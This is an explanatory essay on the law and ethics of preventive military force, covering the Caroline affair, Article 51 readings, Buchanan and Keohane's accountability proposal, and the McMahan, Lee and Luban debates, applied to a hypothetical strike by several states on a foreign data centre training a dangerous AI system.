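# Accountability for the preventive use of force, and whether it could legitimate enforcement against AI projects

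## Preemption, prevention and the law on using force

Preventive force is military action against a threat that is neither present nor imminent, such as bombing a neighbour's half-built weapons plant. International law forbids any state to use it on its own authority. The United States justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which it led, chiefly by weapons of mass destruction that nobody then found. After the invasion, several philosophers and political scientists looked for a middle course between banning preventive force outright and letting states decide for themselves when to use it. *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), a detailed early proposal by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, would let states act preventively if they argue their case to others beforehand, submit to an impartial evaluation afterwards, and accept sanctions if the evaluation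 goes against them.

The same idea bears on a newer problem. Suppose that five governments conclude, from satellite pictures and a defector's testimony, that a data centre in a sixth country is training an AI system that could kill a great many people, whether because its makers want a weapon or because they cannot control what they are making. The five ask the UN Security Council to authorise force, and a permanent member vetoes the resolution. Their air forces could destroy the building in a night. (Some people already want states to have that option: a draft AI treaty of 2025 provides for sabotage, seizure or military force against prohibited projects.)

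Without a scheme of accountability, the five decide in private, strike, and disclose only what they choose. Under such a scheme, they would first have to tell a named audience what they believe is happening in the building, how they know, and why cutting off its chips or electricity would not be enough. They would also agree in advance to let reviewers examine the intelligence and the site after the strike. If the reviewers found their claims false, the five would owe some form of redress, such as compensation. The law would still prohibit the strike, but the scheme might affect whether the five had a right to act, and whether anyone else had reason to believe that they did.

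### Preemptive and preventive strikes

A preemptive strike is a first strike against an attack that is about to happen. A preventive strike is meant to avert harm that is, in Buchanan and Keohane's definition, "neither presently occurring nor imminent".

In the first case, State A's bombers have taken off and will reach State B's cities in forty minutes. B attacks them in the air. Although no bomb has fallen yet, hardly anyone would call B the aggressor. In the second case, A has called up its reserves and moved armoured divisions to the border, but it may be bluffing. B hits the divisions before they move. Buchanan and Keohane note that the usual notion of an imminent attack, though vague, covers forces mobilised "with apparently aggressive intent" as well as aircraft already on their way. B's strike is therefore still preemptive, though B now has to judge A's intentions as well as track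 its forces. In the third case, A is building a plant that might yield a warhead in four years, and B bombs the plant as a preventive measure.

The harm B fears may well be greatest in the third case, but B also has to guess much more than in the other two. B must assume that the programme will succeed, that A will not abandon it or bargain it away, that A will use the weapon, and that no milder measure will stop the programme in the meantime. A paper from the Stanley Center, an American policy foundation, puts a burden of proof even on a state that strikes preemptively, which must show that the attack it feared was real and imminent and might face some later judgment, "if only political", if it turns out that no attack was coming. A state that fires at a construction site should be at least as accountable to others as one that fires at a mobilising army.

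Governments blur "preemption" and "prevention", usually by choosing the word that makes their actions look better. The 2002 US national security strategy used "preemptive" for strikes against enemies whose time and place of attack remained uncertain. *Beyond Preemption* (Daalder, 2007) quotes a Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, who defined pre-emption to include measures that stop a threat from emerging "long before there is a need to confront it". Such measures are preventive. The attack on the data centre is also preventive, unless someone is already using the system against its victims.

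### The *Caroline* and Webster's formula

Lawyers usually trace the requirement of imminence to a dispute over an American steamboat, the *Caroline*. In December 1837, during a rebellion against British rule in Canada, rebels and American sympathisers held Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River, and the *Caroline* carried men and supplies to them from the New York shore. The local British commander, Colonel McNab, planned to destroy her at the island. By nightfall on 29 December she had returned to the American side, but he sent his men across the river anyway. They set her on fire and cast her loose, and the current carried her over Niagara Falls. Kearley, in *Raising the Caroline*, says two people died, while Waxman (2018), in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, thinks it was probably one.

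Britain pleaded self-defence, and the dispute subsided until 1840, when New York arrested a British subject, Alexander McLeod, and charged him with murder for his alleged part in the raid. On 24 April 1841 the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote to the British minister in Washington that Britain had to show a "necessity of self-defense" that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its men, even if they were entitled to enter American territory, had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive" there. Webster repeated the passage on 27 July 1842 to Lord Ashburton, whom Britain had sent to settle its disputes with the United States. Ashburton accepted the standard but denied that Britain had failed to meet it. In Waxman's account, the two governments agreed on the law and left their disagreement about the facts unresolved.

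Modern lawyers derive the tests of necessity, immediacy and proportionality from the letter. Taken literally, the letter's formula is so strict that a government with time to call a cabinet meeting would fail it, because that leaves a moment for deliberation.

The affair is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Webster was writing about a peacetime raid on the soil of a country that claimed to have done nothing wrong. Kearley finds that writers on international law applied his words only to cases of that kind until the era of the UN Charter, when they made them a test for self-defence in general. In Webster's day, states needed no legal ground for going to war. The British also did not strike first. The Canadian law professor Craig Forcese, whose book on the affair Waxman reviews, points out that the rebels had occupied Canadian territory and shelled the mainland for weeks before the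 raid. He calls the later use of the case for anticipatory self-defence "astonishing". Opinio Juris' *The Other Carolines* (2020) questions whether the law of the time can be inferred from what the two governments wrote. It compares this to lawyers in 2199 reconstructing the law of 2020 from what Washington and Tehran wrote about the American killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Those lawyers would learn what two interested governments had claimed, but most lawyers of 2020 disagreed with both.

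These are good objections to the historical account, but they weaken the rule less, because customary law can grow out of a misreading if enough states follow it. None of them changes the fact that Webster's letter put the burden of proof on the state that had used force. Britain took up that burden years late, by correspondence, and no third party ever ruled on whose facts were right.

### What the UN Charter permits

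Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, signed in 1945, forbids members to use or threaten force against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence". The two exceptions relevant here are authorisation by the Security Council and self-defence.

Article 39 of Chapter VII empowers the Council to determine that a "threat to the peace", a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists, and to decide how to respond. The Council can order sanctions under Article 41, or military force under Article 42 if it considers that sanctions would be inadequate or they have already proved so. Nothing in this wording requires the threat to be imminent. In 2003 Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed a panel of sixteen senior figures to review the rules on force. Consistent with this wording, the panel's 2004 report said that states with good arguments and good evidence for preventive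 action should take them to the Council, which can authorise it. According to Daalder, the panel thought this applied to distant threats as much as to present ones. It refused to let states act preventively by themselves because "allowing one to so act is to allow all."

Preventive force can be lawful, but a state cannot lawfully decide on it alone. Buchanan and Keohane follow most authorities in describing the law this way, though they concede that lawyers dispute the details. In practice, the lawful route through the UN Security Council has achieved little. Joyner observed in *Jus ad Bellum in the Age of WMD Proliferation* in 2008 that nobody had successfully used the Council to authorise anticipatory force against weapons of mass destruction.

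One obstacle is the veto held by the Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a decision of substance needs nine votes out of fifteen, including the concurring votes of all five. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council deals with peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it deals with enforcement under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto action against itself or a friend. The United States and China could therefore each block a mandate to act against a data centre on their own territory. This effect was more or less intended. The political scientist Inis Claude, whom Buchanan and Keohane quote, compared the veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit", because when the great powers are in sharp conflict, it is safer for the Council to stop working than to take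 sides in a war between them.

Two more provisions block apparent ways around the Charter's limits on force. Article 53 bars regional bodies from taking enforcement action without the Council's authorisation, except against the enemy states of the Second World War, so an alliance cannot gain the power to enforce by calling itself regional. Under Article 103, a member's obligations under the Charter prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. Buchanan and Keohane mention the suggestion that the Genocide Convention, which obliges its parties to prevent genocide, might permit preventive force for that purpose, but reply that Article 103 makes this contestable. An AI treaty would meet the same difficulty, because Article 2(4) would prevail over any promise among its members to bomb outsiders' data centres.

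### Three readings of self-defence

That leaves Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. Lawyers have argued over the two quoted phrases for eighty years. States must immediately report to the Council any action they take under the article.

On the strict reading of Article 51, states may use force in self-defence only once an attack has taken place or at least begun. Ian Brownlie, a leading advocate of this view, asked in 1963 why anyone would write a specific condition into a treaty if older and wider rights continued regardless. Derek Bowett had argued in 1958 that states keep the rights they had before the Charter except where they gave them up, and that the responsible committee at the San Francisco conference, where states drafted the Charter, had thought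 Article 2(4) did not affect the right of self-defence. Many commentators draw the same conclusion from the word "inherent" in Article 51. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that customary law on self-defence continues to exist beside the Charter but, as Joyner notes, it laid down no rule for cases where the two clearly conflict. The burning of the steamboat Caroline still matters because anyone who thinks Article 51 preserved the older custom has to say what that custom was, and most use Webster's formula from that case.

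The middle reading also allows force against an imminent attack. Annan's panel accepted this reading, affirming a right to act preemptively when an attack is "truly imminent", according to UN News's *High-level panel named by Annan proposes far-reaching changes to bolster UN*. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic told the London news site Middle East Eye that many international lawyers and some states also accept it, while other states, especially in the Global South, do not. In the site's *Are the US–Israeli strikes on Iran justified under international law?* (2026), he distinguished two versions of the reading. In one, imminence is temporal, meaning that the attack is about to come. In the other, it is causal, meaning that the attacker has the intent and the capability, and now is the last chance to stop the attack,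 whenever it would have come.

The widest reading of the right to self-defence would permit force against long-term or hypothetical threats. According to Milanovic, virtually all states and legal experts reject this reading because it would let any state strike whenever it perceived a distant danger.

| Reading of Article 51 | Bombers in the air | Army mobilising | Weapons programme, years to go | Who holds it |
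|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only after an armed attack | Only if the attack has already begun | No | No | Many scholars; some states, especially in the Global South |
| Also when an attack is about to happen | Yes | Yes, if the attack is close | No | Some states; many lawyers; the 2004 panel |
| Also at the last chance to stop an intended attack | Yes | If there is intent and no later chance | If there is intent and no later chance | Some states and lawyers |
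| Also against distant threats | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost nobody |

Daalder claims that after September 2001 most major powers came to accept acting early, which would suggest that the widest reading has some support. But the statements he quotes from Washington, London, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo do not all support that reading. The French government spoke of an "explicit and confirmed threat", and the Japanese minister Shinzo Abe spoke of bombing missile bases when nothing else would prevent a missile attack. Both statements could fit the middle reading. Only the American and Russian statements clearly go beyond it.

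How states justify attacks they have actually carried out is better evidence, and it points to caution. Christine Gray, whose study of state practice Joyner quotes at length, found that states rarely invoke anticipatory self-defence, even against imminent attacks. They prefer to stretch the concept of an armed attack to cover their case. She takes this as a sign that they doubt the wider doctrine would be accepted. They might only be leading with their safest argument, but that would still suggest they consider anticipatory self-defence less safe. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a "clear violation" of the Charter. Joyner adds that Israel's claim about a secret Iraqi weapons programme was later vindicated. That did not make the strike lawful, since no attack was imminent. A later review of the kind Buchanan and Keohane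 propose would focus on whether Israel's claims were accurate.

Modern weapons pose the strongest challenge to the middle reading. Daalder argues that the line between imminent and latent threats made sense when an attack required the mobilisation of a mass army, but loses much of its meaning when a state can launch a missile, or hand a bomb to terrorists, with little or no warning. The last-window test is meant to address that worry while keeping the imminence requirement, but it leaves a great deal to judgment. After Israel struck Iran in June 2025, *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law*, published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy, found the requirement met. It allowed for a "contextual" as well as a temporal construction of imminence and gave weight to Israeli intelligence about a planned attack. *Israel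 (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), also from the Lieber Institute, reached the opposite conclusion. According to Just Security, an online forum on law and security, Milanovic also thought the operation almost certainly illegal.

The last-window test is the only accepted reading that might justify force against the data centre, but it fails on intent. The five governments may be right that this is their last chance, since a finished system can be copied and moved. But the test also requires an attacker who intends to attack. If the developers mean no harm and are merely about to lose control of what they are building, there may be no attacker, however many people would die.

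### Legality, legitimacy and accountability

Even if the strike would be illegal, it would not necessarily be wrong, and someone might still have the right to order it. The standard example is Kosovo. In 1999 NATO's nineteen members bombed Serbia for seventy-eight days to stop its forces from driving out Kosovo's Albanian population. Daalder explains that this fitted neither exception in the Charter, because NATO was defending citizens of the state it was attacking, and the Council had not authorised the war because Russia had made clear that it would veto any such resolution. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, led by the judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham, examined the war the following year. It concluded that the intervention had been "illegal but legitimate": illegal because the Council had not approved it, and legitimate because diplomacy was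 exhausted and the war freed most of Kosovo's people from a long oppression.

Legality is conformity with the law, here mainly the UN Charter. Legitimacy has two senses, and arguments about force often switch between them. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to decide or to act, so that others have reason to respect its decisions even when they would have decided differently. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people generally believe it has that right. A survey can establish whether people hold that belief, but not whether the belief is correct. A coalition that hides how weak its evidence is may persuade many people that it has a right to act when it does not, while a coalition with an excellent case may convince nobody.

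The commission's verdict was normative. On sociological legitimacy, Daalder reports on three years of workshops that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held with officials and scholars from several continents. Most participants from outside the United States saw the Security Council as the main or only body that could authorise force other than in self-defence. They had some sympathy for regional organisations as a second best. They did not accept that a good outcome could legitimate an intervention by itself, although Daalder thinks something like that had happened over Kosovo, and he wonders whether they would have felt differently if the weapons had been found in Iraq. Workshops with invited experts don't measure world opinion, but these suggest that the five governments could not rely on success to convince others of their right to act, and would need a procedure that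 others recognised.

A state is accountable for its use of force when it must answer to identified others, under standards set beforehand, and faces a penalty if it falls short. Buchanan and Keohane take this definition from the political scientist Andreas Schedler, adding that his word "punishment" covers penalties of any kind. Advance justification, or ex ante accountability, requires the state to present its reasons and evidence before using force. Later review, or ex post accountability, examines whether the state's claims were true, or at least reasonable.

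By that definition, existing law provides very little accountability. A state that invokes Article 51 has to report to the Security Council, which serves as an audience. But Buchanan and Keohane complain that the state reports on itself, the Charter contains no criteria for judging the report, and a bad report has no consequences. Criminal law provides a penalty for aggression, which is a crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court, but according to Middle East Eye no leader of a state has ever faced prosecution for it. The court also has no jurisdiction over aggression by the leaders of states outside the statute, including the United States and Israel. Buchanan and Keohane want an impartial body to write the report, on questions of fact and reasonableness, with penalties attached. They would also hold opponents of force to account, so in the case of the data centre, the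 government that cast the veto would have to answer for what it had told the Council.

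## Whether preventive force can be just at all

Rules of accountability for preventive force are worth having only if such force is sometimes right. If it is always wrong, then five governments that strike the data centre act wrongly even if they explain the strike beforehand and open their files afterwards.

Most philosophers who argue about this start from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the best-known modern work of just war theory, which covers when states may fight and whom their soldiers may kill. Walzer found Webster's formula from the *Caroline* affair too strict. He would let a state strike first on three conditions: its enemy has shown a manifest intent to injure it, the enemy is actively preparing to do so, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. His chief example was Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, after Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli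 ships and moved its army into Sinai. Under these conditions, Israel had to point to something Egypt was already doing, though it did not need to know exactly when Egypt would attack. A neighbour that is merely growing richer and better armed may make waiting dangerous, but it does not meet the other two conditions.

Walzer therefore rejected preventive war. The philosopher David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), reduces the case for it to two claims: the war protects something worth protecting, the state's own security, and it is better to fight now than later. Walzer argued that even if both claims are sometimes true, states that act on them will fight "innumerable and fruitless wars", a phrase he took from Edmund Burke. He also doubted that anyone could make the necessary calculations, since nobody can both fight a war and not fight it and then compare the results. His other objection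 applies even to a single preventive war, because the attacker kills soldiers who are engaged in "entirely legitimate (nonthreatening) activities", such as drilling or mending trucks, and who have done nothing to the people killing them.

### From stopping atrocities to preventing them

Buchanan and Keohane start from the basic human rights of all persons rather than from the rights of states. The moral argument of *The Preventive Use of Force* has three premises:

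1. Outsiders may sometimes use force to stop massive violations of basic human rights that are under way.
2. If so, they may sometimes use force to stop such violations before they begin.
3. People may resist those who wrongfully impose a grave risk on them or on others, even if the harm has not yet come.

They conclude that preventive force is not wrong in principle, though they think it justifiable only within a suitable set of institutions.

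Anyone who accepts humanitarian intervention accepts the first premise, and the second seems to require little more. Suppose a government is planning a massacre for next month and has already drawn up lists of names and handed out weapons. If outsiders may intervene once the killing starts, it would be odd to make them wait until a thousand people have died.

But the example is persuasive in large part because of the lists and the weapons. Suppose there were none, and researchers instead predicted a massacre in the same country from its history, a drought and the date of an election, using a method that has been right nine times out of ten. Nobody has planned anything yet. The massacre is at least as likely as before, but it is much less clear whom outsiders could attack, or for what. The second premise seems to hold only where someone has already done something wrong, so it depends on the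 third.

Buchanan and Keohane defend the third premise with an analogy to the criminal law of conspiracy. Police can arrest people who have agreed to bomb a railway station and started collecting explosives, even if they have hurt nobody and the planned bombing is months away. The plotters cannot claim to be innocent, because the plot itself wrongfully puts other people in danger. The same applies to a government that plots a massacre or an attack on its neighbours.

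### What makes a target liable

The philosopher Steven Lee criticized this argument in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005). He argued that anyone who wants to justify preventive force must show how a state could be morally liable to attack when its aggression is "expected rather than actual". He thought Buchanan and Keohane had not shown this.

A person is liable to attack if they have forfeited, through their own conduct, their right not to be attacked, so that attacking them does not wrong them. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, who has done the most to develop this idea, distinguishes liability from deserving harm. A man who tries to stab a stranger is liable to lethal force if nothing less will stop him. If he drops the knife and runs, he may still deserve punishment, but the stranger may no longer kill him. A person is liable only to force that is necessary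 to avert the harm and proportionate to it.

Lee ties liability to causing harm. In the notes to *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal*, he allows that people may defend themselves even against an attacker who is not to blame, but not by harming a bystander, because only the attacker is causally responsible for the harm. A state that has not attacked anyone looks more like the bystander. This also explains why he thinks it is a mistake to treat humanitarian and preventive intervention as morally similar. A government that is massacring its citizens has made itself liable, unlike one that might one day attack its neighbour. If Lee is right, one can accept Buchanan and Keohane's first premise without accepting the second.

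Lee (2007), in *Preventive Intervention*, also argues from the law of conspiracy, under which a conviction requires the plotters to have taken some action that sets their intention in motion. He proposes to call an attack "incipient" once the attacker has put its intention into action, and to call force preemptive if the attack is incipient and preventive if it is not. On that definition, the law of conspiracy supports preemptive force and counts against preventive force.

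Lee's argument succeeds partly by broadening the definition of preemption. A man who rents a van in January for a bombing he plans for June has taken an action that sets his intention in motion, but the bombing is not imminent. If renting the van makes the attack incipient, then much of what others call preventive force, such as bombing a weapons plant whose owner has a plan of attack, is preemptive in Lee's sense. Lee would still condemn attacks on states that have formed no plan or have not begun to act on one. But so might Buchanan and Keohane, since their third premise applies only to wrongfully imposed risks.

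They published a reply, *Justifying Preventive Force*, in the same 2005 issue of the Carnegie Council's journal *Ethics & International Affairs*. Their own premises imply that the target need not have attacked anyone, because imposing a grave risk on others is already a wrong and can itself make the target liable. The dispute therefore depends on the third premise, specifically on whether a state can wrong others by endangering them before it begins to attack.

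McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006), uses two imaginary cases to argue that preventive force can be just. In the first, doctors find a rare combination of genes in a five-year-old boy who has committed no crime. More than 99 per cent of people with it become serial killers, whatever treatment they receive. Perhaps society may lock him up for life, but it would be doing him a grave injustice for the sake of other people and would owe him compensation. In the second case, an illness is about to paralyse you for a time. An old enemy has told you that he will kill you while you are helpless, and you have found the plan in his diary. The police don't believe you, and you can neither flee nor hire a guard. McMahan thinks that you may kill him now without wronging him. The cases differ because the enemy has planned a murder and begun to carry it out, even though the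 boy may be more likely to kill.

States can resemble the enemy in two ways. The first is by committing a lesser offence connected with the attack their victims fear. If Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction in 2003, McMahan argues, it would have been breaking the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War of 1991. That breach alone would hardly have justified a war, but the weapons would also have made a later attack possible, and a war might have been proportionate to the breach and the danger together. The offence has to contribute to the danger. A violent husband makes himself liable to defensive force by holding his wife captive, because that puts her life at risk, but not by cheating on his taxes.

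Other states are already planning and preparing an attack. McMahan's example is Iraq, whose Osirak reactor Israel bombed. He gives weight to Iraq's refusal to sign the 1949 armistice with Israel, and to an official Baghdad newspaper's description of the reactor as meant for use "against the Zionist enemy". Bombing the reactor after it started up would also have spread radioactive material. The case is less clear-cut than he suggests. A hostile newspaper and an unfinished reactor are weaker evidence of a planned attack than a diary with a murder plan in it, and McMahan concedes that Israel had no particular attack to fear. He also says that the raid caused no casualties, but the usual count is ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

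McMahan even thinks that forming an intention to kill can be enough for liability, because it raises the victim's risk. Lee compares this to punishing thought crimes and objects that people can control themselves and change their minds, and should have the chance to do so. McMahan answers that an innocent person should not have to bear a high risk of murder so that a would-be murderer can reconsider. This disagreement matters little in practice, because an intention with no outward signs gives nobody evidence to act on.

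McMahan has the stronger argument about plans and preparations. A government that has planned an unjust attack and is building the means to carry it out has already wronged its intended victims. This refutes the view that preventive force always attacks the innocent, but it doesn't justify force against a state that is merely becoming stronger. It also leaves unclear whether preventive force can be just against people who endanger others without meaning harm, as the developers of a dangerous AI system might.

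### The soldiers and civilians who would die

In McMahan's later essay *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, the main difficulty is that preventive attacks mostly hit people other than the leaders who are planning a war. Those leaders are usually out of reach, so the attacker kills soldiers at their home bases, who may know nothing of the plan.

On the traditional view, soldiers lose their immunity because they pose a threat. A soldier asleep in barracks in peacetime poses none, so the tradition seems to protect him. Its defenders could say that membership of the armed forces is enough in wartime and that the surprise attack itself begins the war. McMahan calls this "moral alchemy", because the attacking leaders would strip the soldiers of their rights just by declaring the attack an act of war. If the victims' government then declined to fight back, so that no war followed,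 the killings would turn out to have been murders.

McMahan's own answer is that soldiers can be liable to preventive attack if they chose to join, even under some pressure, and would probably obey an order to fight. By enlisting, and often by swearing an oath of obedience, they took the foreseeable risk of being used to fight an unjust war. McMahan compares them to a careful driver whose car goes out of control through no fault of hers and heads for a pedestrian. If one of the two must die, he thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver, because the driver chose an activity with a known risk of killing someone.

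This doctrine is harsh, and McMahan admits that not everyone shares his judgment of the driver. He agrees that many soldiers join under heavy pressure, which reduces their liability. But he holds that soldiers who enlist for honourable reasons, expecting to defend their country against aggression, can also be liable if their government is in fact preparing a war of aggression, even if they could not have known it. By this reasoning, a nineteen-year-old recruit may forfeit his right to life because of a secret meeting in the capital. It seems more plausible that killing him wrongs him and that the attacker needs some other justification.

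Civilians are the harder problem for anyone who relies on liability. Lister (2011), in *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?*, reviewed essays in which Buchanan, writing later on his own, argued that many of the soldiers killed in a preventive war would be legitimate targets, especially if the attacker first offered them the chance to surrender. That offer would be hard to make before a surprise air raid. Lister was not fully persuaded, but he was more surprised that Buchanan said so little about civilians. Even "pinpoint" attacks almost always kill some civilians, and an attacker can be far surer of killing them than of needing to attack.

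Killing people who are not liable can be justified only by necessity, meaning that it prevents a much greater evil. McMahan requires the number saved to exceed the number killed if the deaths are a side effect, and to exceed it substantially if the attacker kills intentionally as a means. The harm that a preventive war averts is speculative, so the attacker has to discount it by the chance that it would never have happened, while the deaths that the war causes are close to certain. McMahan infers that if preventive war has to rest on necessity, only a "near-apocalyptic" threat could justify it. Even then, the attacker wrongs the non-liable people it kills by overriding their right to live, and in McMahan's view they are owed compensation, though compensating the dead is difficult.

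### A permission that every state can use

A particular preventive strike might pass all these tests, but Luban asks what would happen if every state were permitted to make such judgments for itself. He judges a rule by how things would go if most states followed it most of the time, and he thinks a general permission for preventive war fails by that standard even if every government acts in good faith.

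Such a permission would allow far more wars, in the situations where judgment is least reliable. Reasonable people disagree about how dangerous a rival is, and fear usually makes people unreasonable. Luban adds that even the rival's leaders may not know what they will want in five years, and that once the war has begun nobody will find out whether the threat was real.

Suppose the rule permits a strike against any threat that a state judges 30 per cent likely to end in an attack, and a hundred states each face one such threat and strike. Assume also that their estimates are accurate, that every strike starts a war, and that every strike removes the threat. The rule then raises the number of wars from 30 to 100, and 70 of those are against countries that would not have attacked. It saves lives overall only if the wars it prevents would have killed, on average, more than 3.3 times as many people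 as the wars it starts. If fear makes the states overestimate the threat and the true likelihood is 10 per cent, 90 of the wars are needless and the prevented wars would have to be more than ten times as deadly.

These sums assume that states would behave the same way if preventive war were permitted, which makes the permission look better than it is. If preventive war is permitted, each of two rivals becomes a threat to the other simply because it might decide to strike first. Luban borrows an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which I shoot a rival in self-defence because he might otherwise shoot me, also in self-defence. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, explains that when nearly everyone follows a rule against striking first, waiting is usually safe, so rivals wait, which makes waiting safer still. Once states abandon the rule, each has reason to fear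 that the other will attack out of fear. Shue allows one exception, for terrorists set on killing whatever anyone else does. Permission to attack them cannot make them more dangerous, although carelessly applying it to other people can turn those people into enemies.

Lee adds two effects on third parties. When a state gets away with a preventive war, the next one becomes easier, because other governments protest less each time. And a state that only wants its neighbour's territory can use prevention as a respectable excuse. The political theorist Chris Brown, in *Self-Defense in an Imperfect World* (2003), points out that if a government renounces prevention altogether, other states are more likely to believe it when it says it must preempt a real attack.

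Luban nevertheless makes an exception for what he calls rogue states, with Hitler's Germany as the model. By the mid-1930s Hitler had preached conquest for years, murdered opponents and begun to rearm, and the governments that believed his talk of peace had good reason not to. Luban identifies a rogue state by its militarism, its ideology favouring violence, its record of acting on that ideology and its growing capacity to threaten others. He argues that an attack by such a state can count as imminent if it is very probable, say 80 per cent, even if it is not close in time. In the illustration, an 80 per cent threshold would mean that 20 in every hundred preventive wars were needless, but it would still save lives if the wars it prevented were more than a quarter deadlier than the ones it started.

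A threshold is easy to abuse if governments may add up risks over time. In Luban's formula, if the chance of attack in any one year is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of an attack within *N* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at 10 per cent, this passes 80 per cent after a little over fifteen years. A rival that will probably not attack in any particular year would then count as an imminent attacker. Luban rules this out by requiring facts about the rival's record, policy and likely intentions as well as a probability.

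He restricts the exception further by allowing only the likely victims to use it. Saddam Hussein's Iraq looked to him like a rogue state, but the evidence suggested that it would have used new weapons against Iran or perhaps Israel. If the weapons programme had been real, those two countries might have had a case for preventive war, but the United States and Britain would not have. He also excludes threats to a country's prosperity, because otherwise Japan could have justified Pearl Harbor.

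Luban's criteria concern what a government has done, so his exception meets Lee's objection better than a general permission does. Its weakness is that governments would apply it to their enemies and never to themselves. McMahan recalls that the Bush administration cited Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, its recent history of aggressive war and its threats against the United States. Critics replied that all three descriptions also fitted the United States, but officials in Washington did not conclude that Iraq was therefore entitled to attack first. Citizens of most countries believe that their own country's threats are just and those against it are unjust, so a narrow exception will soon broaden if each state applies it for itself.

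### What institutions can and cannot add

If the problem is who applies the rule, the solution may be to let someone else decide. Kaufman (2005), in *What's Wrong With Preventive War?*, argues that just war doctrine, like common sense, permits preventive war that is necessary and proportionate, and has never required an attack to be under way. The UN Charter moved the right to decide on such a war from individual states to the Security Council. The right would return to states only if the Council proved wholly ineffective, which Kaufman did not think had happened.

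Kaufman's reading of the tradition seems to contradict McMahan's, since McMahan says that traditional just war theory rules out preventive war. They may be describing different periods. McMahan means the doctrine that soldiers are fair targets because they pose a threat, and he notes that writers began to equate the innocent with the unthreatening only after the tradition's early, classical period. Either way, Kaufman's answer depends heavily on the Council, and it leaves open what counts as wholly ineffective. The five governments facing a veto over the data centre would be tempted to cite that veto as proof that the Council is wholly ineffective.

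An outside body could reduce some of the errors Luban describes. It could check whether a threat that a government puts at 30 per cent is closer to 10, or whether sanctions would be enough. Lee grants that authorisation might lead to better consequences. But he expects it to restrain other states only if they respect the authority that gives it, and he saw little such respect in 2007. Lister is more doubtful, because states that want a war have every incentive to withhold intelligence that weakens their case, and a group can talk itself into a mistake as easily as a single government can.

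Authorisation does not, however, make a target liable to attack. Lee compares a UN mandate for a preventive attack to a law that authorises preventive detention. The law makes the detention legal, but the prisoner has still done nothing. In *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, McMahan made a similar complaint about Doyle, a political scientist who had proposed new laws and institutions for dealing with threats that are not imminent. McMahan agreed with most of the proposals but thought that Doyle had largely overlooked a moral constraint on preventive war. Whether a government has plotted an attack, or a soldier has chosen to serve it, is a fact about the past, so a committee can only discover it.

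So an institution should not only test the attacker's fears but also ask what the target has done to make itself liable, who would be killed, and whether those people share in the responsibility. It also needs to provide redress for more than false claims. Under a scheme that penalises states only for false claims, a coalition whose intelligence proved correct would owe nothing, even if its bombs killed people who were not liable. McMahan's account implies that the coalition would still owe their families compensation.

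## The Bush doctrine and the tests proposed in reply

In September 2002, a year after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush's administration published a National Security Strategy in which the United States reserved the right to decide for itself which distant threats to attack. This policy, which commentators came to call the Bush doctrine, started most of this debate.

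### The case for acting early

The strategy's fifth chapter, the White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, starts from the accepted rule that a state may strike first against an imminent attack. Lawyers had usually looked for a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces as evidence of one. The administration argued that its new enemies, terrorists and "rogue states", would never mobilise like that because they knew they would lose a conventional war. It used "rogue states" to mean governments that brutalised their own people, flouted international law, sponsored terrorism and sought weapons of mass destruction. Because these enemies would rely on weapons they could hide and use without warning, the administration argued that the concept of an imminent threat had to change. The United States would act first if necessary, "even if uncertainty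 remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

Much of this is persuasive. McMahan explains that waiting to be attacked once seemed reasonable because a state could try to deter an attacker by threatening things the attacker valued, and could often still defend itself if deterrence failed. But nobody can defend a city after a nuclear bomb has gone off in a shipping container, and the threat of retaliation does little to deter a bomber who expects to die.

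Rogue states are a different problem because their rulers usually want to live. Michael Doyle, the political scientist whose proposals McMahan commented on, rejected the Bush doctrine and thought that Saddam Hussein had been rational enough to be deterred from using chemical weapons against American forces or Israel during the crisis over Kuwait. But in the Carnegie Council's *Striking First* (2008), a public debate on Doyle's book of the same name, he said he thought no one would have driven Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 at the risk of a nuclear attack on Israel, Europe or the United States. A ruler can use a nuclear weapon to protect a conquest without firing it, which is one reason to stop him from getting it.

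An essay in The American Interest, a US policy magazine, sets out two more of the administration's arguments. One was the danger of waiting too long; Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, said she did not want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud. The other was that the Security Council could not be relied on to act in time. *The "Bush Doctrine": Can Preventive War Be Justified?*, a later defence, adds that states have fought dozens or even hundreds of wars without the Council's permission, including NATO's war over Kosovo. The Heritage Foundation's *The New National Security Strategy* suggests that a credible threat to strike might discourage governments from seeking the weapons, in which case the doctrine could prevent some of the wars it permits. But a government that expected an attack might instead hurry to arm itself first.

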